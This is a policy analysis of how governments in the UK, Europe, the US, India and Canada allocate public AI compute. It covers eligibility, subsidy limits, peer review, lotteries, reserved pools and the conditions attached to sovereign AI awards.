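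Officials can still reject an application because of its unscored paperwork. For Rapid Access, they check whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value to it, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. Only small and medium-sized firms on the UK company register can use this route, and only to develop products they have not yet launched. In November 2025 UKRI's *AIRR Rapid Access route* allowed up to two months between application and access, and the limit is now two weeks.

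Gateway accepts applications from universities, companies of any size and other organisations. Officials ask what is new in the project's use of AI, what it will produce and which government priority it supports. When computing hours run short, they favour applicants who have never used AIRR. They do not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next batch, so teams have to submit them again.

On both routes, the team can choose a start date up to a month after applying but cannot postpone it. The three months run from that date even if the data isn't ready. Applicants also choose between Isambard-AI, which uses Nvidia chips, and Zenith, which the University of Cambridge built with AMD and Dell. Because the machines differ, a speed measured on one doesn't reliably predict the speed on the other.

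A team that has used more than 90% of its award while time remains can ask once for another 50%. This would give a firm on Rapid Access a total of 30,000 GPU-hours, just above the 29,500 that the 7-billion-parameter model needs at 40% of peak speed. Relying on the extra hours would be risky, because UKRI reassesses the subsidy first and the total leaves almost no spare hours for a failed run.

The AI open access call offered awards of 50,000 GPU-hours or more and favoured scientific fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. An academic lead had to hold at least a lecturer's post, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* limited each lead to one application. Small and medium-sized firms had to choose between this call and the Sovereign AI offer.

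Applicants to the open call also had to review one another's proposals. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each agreed to assess up to five within three to four weeks, without using generative AI. Anyone who missed the deadline would automatically be disqualified. The call closed in mid-July and projects started from 24 August, so the reviewing fell in the summer holidays, and a project lead who hadn't planned for it could lose a strong proposal.

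The cloud pilot aimed to select about 20 projects. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) assessed them on national benefit, likely impact, the difference its support would make and the team's ability to deliver. The *Cloud access call* warned that evaluators would give an unclear answer the lowest mark the evidence justified, and BIST offered no individual feedback. Engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, help winners who need support with their software.

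### What free compute costs a British company

Free computing time can give a firm an advantage over its competitors, so the Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies to every AIRR award. UKRI limits the share of a project's eligible costs that the compute can make up, and the firm has to fund the rest. Academic organisations are exempt. The minimum contribution follows from the limit:

Firm's own spending = value of compute × (1 − limit) ÷ limit

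The limit depends on the firm's size and on the type of work. Industrial research looks for new knowledge that could lead to a product, while experimental development uses existing knowledge to build and test one. For compute worth £400,000, the contributions are:

| Firm | Limit for industrial research | Firm's own spending | Limit for experimental development | Firm's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
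| Micro or small | 70% | £171,000 | 45% | £489,000 |
| Medium | 60% | £267,000 | 35% | £743,000 |
| Large (Gateway only) | 50% | £400,000 | 25% | £1,200,000 |

A small firm doing industrial research therefore needs a project with total eligible costs of at least £571,000. If officials classify the same work as experimental development, the total rises to £889,000, and the firm must contribute another £317,000. Feasibility studies have the same limits as industrial research. The firm spends its contribution on the project rather than paying it to the government, and UKRI particularly welcomes spending on software development and staff training in AI.

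In its rules for another programme, UKRI (2026) defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to £15 million, and a medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to £54 million. A start-up that grows past 50 staff before it applies could therefore need to raise about £95,000 more for the same £400,000 of industrial research.

To use the formula, a firm needs to know the value of its GPU-hours in pounds, but none of the four AIRR routes publishes an official rate. The firm should ask UKRI for one before setting its budget. At an illustrative £2.50 per GPU-hour, a full Rapid Access award would be worth £50,000, and a small firm would have to spend about £21,000 on industrial research or £61,000 on experimental development. The open call's maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours would be worth £3.5 million. To accept it, a small firm would need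 £1.5 million or £4.3 million of its own, so most small firms' budgets would limit their awards to well below the official ceiling.

The £400,000 in the table is the most a firm could receive from the cloud pilot. BIST planned to award those credits under a "streamlined route", a set of terms that the government has already judged to comply with the Act. The UK government's *Subsidy Control* annex for another grant under this route gives the same limits for feasibility studies and industrial research.

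Officials want a firm's full subsidy history because mistakes can expose the award to a legal challenge. A subsidy given under the streamlined route is protected from challenge on subsidy grounds only if it meets the route's terms. The UK government's *Research, Development and Innovation Streamlined Route Guidance* requires the awarding body to ask whether the firm has received other public support for the same project and, if so, to follow rules for adding the amounts together. An earlier innovation grant can therefore reduce how much compute a firm may accept. The awarding body must also enter any subsidy above £100,000 in a public database, where competitors can see it.

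### Who gets free time in Europe

Large companies, unlike small AI firms, normally pay for time on EuroHPC's machines. However, a large company taking part in a research project funded through an EU programme such as Horizon Europe can apply for free time through the science call, which is also open to universities and public bodies. EuroHPC JU directs all other industrial users to its three industrial modes.

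Of those modes, Playground is for newcomers and works on a first-come, first-served basis. Fast Lane is meant for applicants who have used a supercomputer before. Large Scale awards last at most a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*.

The science call is slower, and its awards last six months. Each proposal gets a technical review and an expert review of its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its implementation. Awards then follow the order in which proposals arrived, so teams have some reason to apply before the last day. A team that just missed the cut-off on 1 September 2026 had to wait until 30 October for the next one and then up to a month for access, or almost three months in all. Some parts of the machines may be full, and EuroHPC JU advises applicants to choose a part that is available.

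### NAIRR and its new operations centre

NAIRR accepts research and teaching projects that involve AI. The lead researcher and every other user must work through an eligible organisation physically located in the United States, but they do not need to be American citizens to use most of the machines. Universities and non-profit organisations of any size can apply, and some companies may qualify.

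The three-page request follows a set outline: roughly one page on the scientific goal, one calculating the computing and storage needed, and the rest on technical support and the team. At least two reviewers assess it. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful projects to machines, and may change the machine or amount requested. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask for their request to be hidden from the private companies.

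A new team can expect to wait about four months from request to first use. The Start-Up route is much quicker because it requires only an online form and one optional page. It gives a team up to three months on a single machine, which is enough to measure speeds for a full request.

These procedures date from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, and they may change. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The new centre will build a single national portal, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the teams that run the pilot.

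The money will not buy more GPUs. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids for the centre, bars it from using the funding to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, carry out research projects, or hold competitions to choose which resources join NAIRR. The funding, which averages $7 million a year, can make NAIRR easier to use, but NAIRR's capacity still depends on other federal budgets and on what companies donate. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months.

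That capacity was modest when Michael and Middelkoop listed it in September 2025. The five federally supported systems with H100-class chips had 1,360 of them in total, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI. Some NAIRR machines also served another national programme. Company donations are even less certain, and the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all paused then.

Demand has grown. The pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators with resources in its first 18 months, and had connected about 900 by two and a half years. The monthly rate nearly doubled, from about 22 in the first 18 months to about 42 in the following year. NSF credits more than 25 private partners with widening access, but a better portal is likely to bring in applicants faster than these partners add chips.

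### Why applications fail

Some applications fail before anyone considers the science. UKRI treats a Gateway or Rapid Access application as ineligible if it contains a link to an outside website, while evaluators for the cloud pilot ignored links. Both Gateway and NAIRR refuse Gmail addresses, and Gateway also bars shared company accounts.

The work itself may be ineligible. A company cannot use AIRR for fundamental research, which UKRI reserves for research organisations. Rapid Access is also unsuitable for a firm that needs GPUs to serve customers of a finished product, because it covers development before launch. In the United States, the equivalent mistake is to request resources for a project that doesn't involve AI.

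Applicants who poorly justify the amount of computing time they request often have the right evidence but don't use it. In an example from Michael and Middelkoop, a team asked for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. To support this, the team cited earlier experiments and training runs that add up to between 5,000 and 5,600 GPU-hours. It may have intended to repeat each one a dozen times or more, but it never said so. It also asked for 40 terabytes of storage after listing about 10 terabytes of data.

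A request they rate as excellent is easier to follow. The team planned 200 training runs across four tasks and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, or 250 per run. It had measured about 500 hours per run on an A100, and noted that H100s were roughly twice as fast and a second type of chip would share the work. A reviewer can check every line of the request against these figures, though it is not clear whether the faster H100s or the second type of chip accounts for the drop from 500 hours to 250.

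Another excellent example contains an arithmetic error. The applicants wanted credit to use an OpenAI model to answer questions from the public. They estimated that they would use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. They gave the total as $1,335 a month, but it should have been $1,375. The error did little harm because they showed their method clearly enough for anyone to correct the total.

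Experience also matters, and not only in the UK open call. NAIRR reviewers look for evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale, and beginners can start to build that experience through the Start-Up route. UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, which closed in January 2026, expected applicants to have used Gateway, but those who had not could treat their first month as a test before receiving their full award.

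Omitting security information causes problems for applicants in both countries. A NAIRR applicant has to declare export-controlled software, confidential datasets and personal health records, because some machines cannot accept them. Some federal facilities also require the citizenship of every team member. A British firm that does not fully describe its foreign partners risks raising compliance concerns, which can block a Rapid Access award.

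### Duties after the award

A successful British applicant receives an offer letter, with a subsidy notice if one is needed, and fills in an equality monitoring form. Logging in to the machine then counts as accepting UKRI's terms. Isambard-AI has a further contract, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. Each user accepts it on behalf of their employer and confirms that they have the authority to do so, while the university excludes its own liability. A company should therefore decide who may accept these terms before its engineers are asked to.

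An award from the open call does not guarantee steady access. UKRI sets usage quotas and can pause a project to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need, though it promises to give as much notice as possible. A team with a fixed release date should allow extra time in its schedule.

The lead researcher has to track the project's use of hours. UKRI awards time in GPU-hours, but Isambard-AI counts it in node-hours, according to *Accounting*, from BriCS, the centre that runs the machine. Each node has four GPUs, so a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears as 2,500 node-hours. A lead researcher who needs an extension has to ask the body that made the award, because BriCS cannot grant one or pass on the request.

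The cloud pilot has unusually severe security terms. Users who break its operating procedures face civil and criminal liability, which can include imprisonment. BIST also expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in its evaluation, although they may withdraw.

NAIRR requires more openness from its users. Research teams must finish within 12 months, share their results, and file progress reports and a final report. The programme also publishes the lead researcher's name, the project's abstract and the resources it received. These terms suit universities better than start-ups that want to keep their methods secret.

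### India's subsidised pool

India relies mainly on private companies to own and run the GPUs. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about Rs 104 billion over five years, companies bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip. The government then subsidises the price for start-ups, researchers and other approved users. By October 2026, 14 companies had bid successfully, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour, and those for an H100 were around Rs 140.

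Users pay a subsidised rate of about Rs 65 an hour, less than one US dollar, for access to a pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. At the average bid price, the state would cover a little over 40% of the cost. Unlike AIRR or NAIRR, this arrangement charges users for every hour, which discourages them from asking for more than they need.

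Applicants in India have asked for little computing time so far. By August 2026, the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, and the whole pool could supply the total in roughly ten days if every GPU were installed and working. The total may leave out time for the 20 national foundation models that the government supports separately, but a senior official also told Business Standard that there was not enough uptake of GPUs in India.

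Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that the country's AI builders were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be true. A start-up may need newer chips than the pool contains, or a large cluster in one place when the available GPUs are spread across 14 suppliers. It may also want to serve customers for years, which a grant for a single project would not cover. There is no firm evidence yet for any of these explanations, and the government would need to know which is right before buying more of the same chips.

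The government still plans to add 10,000 GPUs in the next round and to buy five years of time on them in advance, so that suppliers have a guaranteed income. If it bought every hour at the earlier average price, it would pay about Rs 50 billion, nearly half of the mission's original budget. This would shift the risk of paying for idle machines from suppliers to the government. For existing GPUs, the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare time to customers worldwide at commercial rates.

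Sahdev thinks the government should spend more on data in India's languages and less on computing, because competition will make computing cheaper without public help. The shortage of chips and memory in late 2026 weakens that argument, since a small Indian laboratory that needs GPUs now cannot count on falling prices. The low uptake is better evidence for his view, because it suggests that cheap GPU-hours alone have not been enough to get many projects started.

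## How officials divide capacity when requests exceed supply

Public programmes seldom have enough machines for everyone who qualifies, so even applicants with sound proposals can receive only a third of the capacity they request, or none. Canadian researchers received 31% of the GPU capacity they requested in 2025. In Australia, 245 applications to the national merit scheme for 2026 totalled more than 2.2 billion hours of computing. That was a record, and nearly three times the available supply, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

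Officials can ration capacity by order of arrival, experts' scores, a formula that reduces every award, lottery, set-asides for particular groups, price, or ministers' priorities. Most programmes combine several of these. Each method encourages different behaviour in applicants, including some that officials don't want.

### First come, first served

First come, first served is the easiest rule to administer. EuroHPC uses it for Playground and, after review, for its science awards. The rule favours teams that hear of a call early and have a proposal ready, and anyone can exploit it by filing a thin proposal on the first day. This does little harm when awards are small and the wait for the next one is short, but if awards are large, a few quick applicants could fill the machine for a year.

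Canada runs a queue alongside its annual competition. Any researcher with an account can submit jobs to the national machines without an award, and the scheduling software gives priority to groups that have used less than their share. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates the machines, reports that many groups get at least as much capacity this way as the competition's minimum award provides. It advises them to keep jobs in the queue at all times, tolerate long waits and request few processors for short periods. A group can therefore get ahead by cutting a long job into small pieces. A team that needs hundreds of linked chips at once can't do that, so it has to compete for an award.

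### Canada's competition

The Alliance holds its Resource Allocation Competition once a year for academics at Canadian institutions. The latest round closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. Applicants request GPUs in "reference GPU units" (RGUs), which let the Alliance measure chips of different power on one scale. Its *Allocations and compute scheduling* rules base a chip's RGU value on its speed at two levels of precision (40% each) and its memory (20%). An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory is worth 4.0 RGUs and an H100 is worth 12.2. One RGU-year is one RGU for one year.

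| GPU capacity, in RGU-years | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests met | 21% | 31% |
| Share of capacity awarded | 81% | 70% |

In 2025, researchers asked for the equivalent of about 3,600 H100s running all year and received about 1,120. New machines had tripled the capacity, but requests nearly doubled. If requests had stayed at their 2024 level, the same awards would have met 57% of them. The longer record also suggests that buying machines will not end the rationing. The Alliance met 73% of GPU requests in 2014, according to its *2023 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2023). Since 2016 the share has never risen above 39%, although about seven times as many GPUs were available in 2023 as in 2016.

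The Alliance left 30% of its GPU capacity out of the 2025 awards, even though it turned away more than two-thirds of the demand. Part of the reason is that it reserves capacity for the open queue, with a target of 20% in 2023. According to its *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*, breakdowns and outages also use up some of the unawarded share. Demand also varied between clusters. In 2025 the Alliance awarded slightly more than 100% of Narval's GPU capacity but only 44% of Trillium's. Applicants who can use more than one cluster therefore have a reason to consider the less popular ones.

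#### Scoring and technical review

More than 100 volunteer academics in ten subject committees score proposals out of 5. Under the Alliance's *RAC application guide* for the 2026 round, research methods count for 70% of the score, and the team's management and computing expertise for 30%. An application that scores 2.0 or lower gets nothing. The average score in 2025 was 3.9, so this threshold probably excludes few applicants. In 2023, applicants needed at least 3.0.

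The criteria have moved away from scientific merit. In 2025 the first criterion was the excellence of the project. For 2026 the Alliance asked reviewers to judge feasibility, the fit between the request and the research, and the likely efficiency of use. It told them to focus on what the project would do, "not on why it is important". A newcomer with a better idea may well score lower than a team with experienced programmers and a record of heavy use. Existing funding also helps, since the Alliance expects anyone who makes a large request to have it.

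Technical staff review each new application separately. They check that the applicant has chosen a suitable machine, that the software is available and runs efficiently on many processors, and that the amount is reasonable. Applicants are expected to answer any questions from the staff within 48 hours.

Reviewers can have a stake in the result too. A committee member who has applied to their own committee must stay out of the discussion of their proposal, but the rules do not stop them from scoring competing proposals. They have an incentive to score those proposals low, because the formula described below depends partly on an applicant's rank. Having several reviewers and a committee discussion makes this harder to do unnoticed but doesn't remove the incentive.

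#### Cutting every award by a formula

The Alliance then scales requests down. Its published formula covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors that do most conventional scientific computing, and measures them in core-years (one processor core for one year). *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) sets out the version for the 2021 competition, which had two steps. The first cut depended on the score. Roughly speaking, an application that outscored 85% of the others kept 85% of its request. The second worked like income tax:

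| Part of the request left after the first step | Cut |
|---|---|
| First 99 core-years | None |
| 100 to 999 | 24% |
| 1,000 and above | 38% |

One applicant scored 4.8 and asked for 230 core-years. The score was high enough that the first step did not reduce the request. The next step left the first 99 core-years intact and cut the other 131 by 24%, to 99.6. The award was 199 core-years, or 87% of the request.

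Lower scores led to much larger cuts. An applicant with a score of 3.7 asked for 428 core-years and received 204. Reversing the tax-like step gives about 237, so the score alone must have reduced the request to roughly that amount. An applicant with 3.0, the lowest score to receive any award that year, asked for 1,900 core-years and received 230.

Cutting the largest requests the most was practical because those who asked for 1,000 core-years or more were 17% of applicants but accounted for 72% of demand. Trimming the many small requests would have saved very little.

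The formula's main weakness is that a bigger request brings a bigger award at any given score, which its designers list as one of its properties. Another applicant who scored 3.7 asked for 1,900 core-years and got 724, more than three times the award of the one who asked for 428. The applicant who scored 4.8 could have received the full 230 by asking for about 271. Applicants who understand this have a reason to inflate their requests, which forces deeper cuts on those who ask honestly.

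For GPUs, the Alliance weighs the overall score, the technical justification, past GPU use, the research area and the size of the group. It says most applicants ask for too much and then underuse what they get because they find their needs hard to estimate, and it recommends trying the GPUs and consulting its staff before applying. But an applicant who expects to lose two-thirds of a request also has a motive to inflate it. The best check is probably the rule that a group with low past use must explain it in its next application, because padding a request then hurts the group's application a year later.

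In 2025 the Alliance cut requests even though it had enough CPU capacity to meet them all. It had 700,192 core-years available and requests for only 491,353, but it still applied a milder version of the formula and granted 84% of the amount requested. At least some of that reduction therefore penalised weak applications rather than rationing scarce capacity.

Cutting everyone's award suits work that a team can do in smaller amounts, such as running 60 simulations instead of 200, but it suits model training badly. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimates on a trillion tokens takes about 29,500 GPU-hours. With 31% of that, the team could train on only 310 billion tokens and might get a model too weak to answer its research question. Some awards are even smaller. In the 2026 round, a livestock-monitoring project received 10 RGU-years of GPU time, according to Dalhousie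 University's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). That is less than one H100 for a year. The minimum request was 25 RGU-years, so the Alliance must have cut the project's request by at least 60%.

SHARCNET's *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* (2025) explains that a GPU award is a target share of a cluster that the scheduler tries to deliver over time, not a stock of hours to spend at will. A group that isn't ready until the last month should not expect to catch up.

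### The UK's open call: applicants as reviewers

The UK's 2026 open call offered 8 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million, enough for 160 awards of the minimum size or five of the maximum. The *AI open access call* sets out no formula for reducing awards. A successful team can therefore plan a complete training run, but each large award displaces up to 28 small ones.

UKRI had the applicants assess one another, a method called distributed peer review. Earlier users include the European Southern Observatory and the Volkswagen Foundation (UKRI, 2026). UKRI expects the method to shorten the process because nobody has to recruit an outside panel. Each applicant rated up to five proposals from one to five stars, and the UK government recommended at least 250 words of comments on each. Reviewers could come from quite different fields, so the method favours proposals that an intelligent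 outsider can follow. A specialist whose case depends on a technical subtlety may do worse than they would with a panel from their own field.

UKRI has tried to prevent tactical marking, in which applicants give rival proposals low scores to improve their own chances. Its rules for an earlier AIRR call, *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), divided applications into two groups and had the applicants in each group review the other group's proposals. Applicants from the same institution could not review each other's proposals. The 2026 call added a separate budget for each review pool. If both groups drew on the same 8 million hours, applicants in one group would gain from marking down the other. With separate budgets, a low score doesn't free any hours for the reviewer who gives it. UKRI can also reject the application of anyone who consistently gives low scores without justification.

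This protection can reduce the number of maximum awards. If two pools had 4 million hours each, only two such awards would fit in each pool, so the call could make four rather than five. A good proposal could also lose in a strong pool while a weaker one won in the other. Dividing the applications at random would make this less likely, but the results would still depend partly on luck.

Evidence on applicant review is encouraging but limited. *Applicants as reviewers* evaluates a Volkswagen Foundation trial that put the same proposals through applicant review and a conventional panel. In Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025), the researchers reported some overlap between the two methods' decisions. According to the University of Sheffield's *How to speed up peer review*, applicant review more than doubled the speed of assessment, which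 is a strong argument for it when chips lose value every year. The partial overlap doesn't show which method chose better, since nobody can observe how the rejected projects would have turned out.

More reviewers would make the scores more consistent. The UK's Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, found that agreement, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*. The standard formula for averaging independent ratings gives about 0.5 for five reviewers. If the open call's reviewers behaved similarly, its scores could separate strong proposals from weak ones, but much of the ranking in between would be due to chance.

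### Drawing lots above a threshold

That noise is the main argument for partial randomisation. After review, officials sorted the open call's proposals into three tiers. The top tier had first claim on the hours, and officials drew lots if there were not enough. Any remaining hours went to the middle tier, also by lot if necessary. For example, if the top tier requested 6 million hours in total, leaving 2 million for 20 middle-tier proposals of 400,000 each, officials could fund five of the 20, so each would have a one-in-four chance.

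In a lottery, a proposal that far exceeds the threshold has no better chance than one that just meets it. The UK allocated capacity to its top tier of proposals first, so applicants still had a reason to write the best proposal they could. The easiest way for an organisation to improve its odds was to submit more applications, because each project lead could apply only once but an organisation could enter as many leads as it had. This gave a large university an advantage over a start-up with one qualified researcher, which a limit per institution would have reduced.

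Research funders have tried lotteries since 2013, starting with the Health Research Council of New Zealand, according to the Research on Research Institute. The British Academy adopted one for its small grants in 2022 to reduce assessors' workload and limit unconscious bias. Early results in the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that winners came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. The academy's chief executive later said that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

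A German foundation used a lottery to decide which applications went on to peer review. Applicants first sent an outline of no more than 1,500 characters. *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter after the change, though other changes over the same period may explain part of the rise. Drawing lots first would be particularly attractive for compute programmes, because teams that lost the draw would not have to prepare benchmarks and detailed estimates. But an exceptional project could be eliminated before anyone had read it properly.

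These results apply imperfectly to supercomputers, where awards are much larger. The British Academy's small grants are worth £10,000. At the illustrative price of £2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, the smallest award in the UK open call is worth £125,000 and the largest £3.5 million. A funder that makes hundreds of small awards can expect good and bad luck to even out. With only a handful of very large ones, a single draw could decide whether a country trains a particular model. Making entry easier also lowers each applicant's odds, because it brings in more applicants without adding capacity. Drawing lots is a fair way to choose between middling requests that reviewers cannot tell apart, but officials should give reasons for awards of a million GPU-hours.

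### Reserved pools

Officials can avoid some of this competition by setting capacity aside. The UK planned up to 6 million GPU-hours over three years for the holders of one set of AI fellowships, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. The starting point was 500,000 hours per fellow, which implies 12 fellows and is ten times the open call's minimum award. The fellows did not have to compete separately for these hours. They filled in a form about their needs, which UKRI used only for planning and did not score.

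Reserved pools give researchers certainty and protect groups that would do badly in open competition. INCITE, an American programme that grants time on three of the government's largest machines, sets aside 10% for people within ten years of their doctorate. It received 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours, and 14 early-career projects won time, according to OLCF (2026), which runs one of the machines. In Canada, three AI clusters are outside the national competition. The University of Alberta's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* describes how their capacity is divided among four groups of users. The first group is holders of prestigious AI research chairs and their equivalents.

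In Australia, members of a pool can face less competition for computing capacity. More than 60 projects from government and university partners applied to a separate scheme at the Pawsey centre, and their requests exceeded the available GPU capacity by 1.4 times and the CPU capacity by 1.6 times. In the open merit scheme, requests at the other national centre came to more than three times its capacity.

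When officials favour a category of applicant, others try to qualify for it. A senior group can put a junior colleague's name on the proposal, or a department can seek affiliation with a favoured institute. Those who qualify also have little reason to give up hours they don't need. UKRI initially gives the fellows equal shares but can pass one fellow's unused time to another, and it may take back compute that sits idle for long periods. The US Energy Department's ALCC programme, which allocates 10 to 30% of the time on several large machines, has scheduled mid-year reductions in its awards from 1 November 2026, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

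The size of each pool of computing time can matter more than how reviewers choose among the applicants to it. The open call's 8 million hours are about a sixth of what Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could deliver in a year of non-stop use. Officials decide how much goes to fellows, start-ups, small firms and the government's own projects before any reviewer sees a proposal. A university or trade body that wants more compute for its members may therefore achieve more by arguing for a larger share than by helping members write better applications.

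### Price

A price such as India's hourly rate discourages inflated requests better than any reviewer can, but it also favours whoever has money. The UK's rule that firms must fund part of their own projects works as an indirect price. Academic organisations are exempt, so the rule doesn't discourage academics from asking for too much. Firms can reduce the real cost by counting staff time and training they had already planned to pay for.

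Canada doesn't charge researchers for computing time, but it does calculate the value of what they receive. The Alliance valued an RGU-year at 1,167 Canadian dollars in 2025, including the cost of buying and running the machines. That comes to about $1.63 for an hour on an H100, and about $16 million for all the GPU time it awarded. Charging even a tenth of the cost would make applicants consider whether they need the last thousand hours in a request. The charge would fall hardest on researchers without grants, so a programme would need to waive it for them.

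### Ministerial priority and the right to pause

None of the methods described so far settles whether fusion research deserves more computing time than medicine. Canada's reviewers no longer consider why a project matters, and a lottery cannot take that into account. Ministers can claim a mandate to make such choices and can act quickly in an emergency. The objections are that they may favour fashionable subjects or well-connected firms, and that researchers usually know more about which projects are likely to work. The trials of applicant review and lotteries did not compare either method with ministers' choices, so the arguments on both sides rest more on principle than on measured results.

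In the UK, ministers' priorities can influence allocation at several stages. The open call scored proposals on how well they matched the government's six priority areas. Applicants can easily relabel their work to match, because one area, "AI for scientific discovery", covers new algorithms, software tools and the early development of AI products, and most AI projects could claim to fit it. After the reviews, officials from UKRI and the department, BIST, made the final allocation, and they had reserved the right to change the assessment process.

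Officials can pause a project even after awarding it computing time, to make room for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements", though they promise to help with rescheduling. A similar rule applies to the fellows' reserved hours, where jobs are scheduled according to the government's objectives. Such a clause is easy to defend for a pandemic or a security emergency, when a public supercomputer may be the only large machine the state can redirect within days. But the call doesn't define an urgent requirement or limit how long a pause may last, and "high-priority projects" could include almost anything a minister favours.

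A pause in the middle of a training run does less damage if the team can catch up afterwards. A project with 1.4 million GPU-hours to use in six months needs about 320 chips on average. If a four-week pause began at the halfway point, the project would need about 460 chips to use its remaining 700,000 hours in the nine weeks left, and UKRI's usage quotas might not allow that. Before accepting an award, the project lead should ask whether a pause would extend the end date and whether the quota would rise afterwards. The team should also save its progress often enough to stop at short notice.

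## What governments ask for in return for compute

Some governments attach stricter conditions than a right to pause a project when they give compute to start-ups or to the builders of a national AI model. Officials choose these recipients partly for what they hope the country will get in return. They may ask for a chance to invest, a model that anyone can download, good performance in local languages, or progress by a fixed date. Such schemes are usually called "sovereign AI". In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, 32% of the sovereign AI projects are efforts to build or adapt models, and another 59% are infrastructure, a category that includes compute access programmes.

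### The UK's Sovereign AI offer

Sovereign AI is a £500 million UK government fund that invests in AI start-ups and gives some of them up to 1 million free GPU-hours each on the AIRR supercomputers. The fund announced its first six compute awards on 16 April 2026, in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Prima Mente builds models of biology to study brain diseases, and Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing. Cosine makes coding agents for defence and other regulated industries. Cursive works on agents that keep learning in use, Doubleword on cheaper ways to run models, and Odyssey on models that learn how the physical world behaves. A seventh company, Callosum, received the fund's first equity investment.

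Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK, though they can also work elsewhere. Odyssey, for example, also operates in California. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. A panel of academics would normally judge only the last two. Recipients undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including UK copyright law.

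The fund also agreed a right of first refusal on new shares with some of the six. This generally means that if a private investor offers to put money into the start-up, the fund can invest first on the same terms. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) describes Cosine's version as an option to take part in the company's next funding round. A founder would need to know how much of a round the fund may take and how quickly it must decide, but the public reports don't state either.

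The government says it wants to ensure that "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources". A right of first refusal does little to achieve this, because the fund still pays the market price. Suppose a company worth £20 million receives a full award, worth £2.5 million at the illustrative £2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, and a year later investors value the company at £100 million. The fund could buy only at the new price, so it would gain nothing from the growth that its compute helped to produce. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at today's price. A warrant for £2.5 million of shares at the old price would give the fund a stake worth £12.5 million, a profit of £10 million before dilution from new shares.

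A right of first refusal should therefore hurt founders much less than a warrant would, but an outside investor may still hesitate to spend weeks assessing a company if the state can then take the investor's place. The company can reduce this problem by limiting the right to part of one funding round and giving the fund a short deadline, such as ten working days.

The state gives companies more than compute. Those the fund invests in get visa decisions within a working day and ten free visas for research staff. In May 2026 Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* also promised £250 million of cloud credits later in the year. Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had argued that research needs "adoption pathways", or ways for new technology to reach customers. Sovereign AI has since begun buying AI from small firms for the health service, defence and other public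 users. It raised the budget for these contracts from £100 million in September to £180 million by early December. A government contract can be worth more to a young company than free compute, because it brings income and a customer whose name reassures others.

#### How much compute start-ups get

The 200-odd applications in the first three months averaged about 335,000 GPU-hours each, a third of the maximum, so most applicants were not simply requesting as much as the rules allowed. But their total of over 67 million far exceeds the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply in a year. (The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) counts 5,444 chips, which gives the same total after rounding.)

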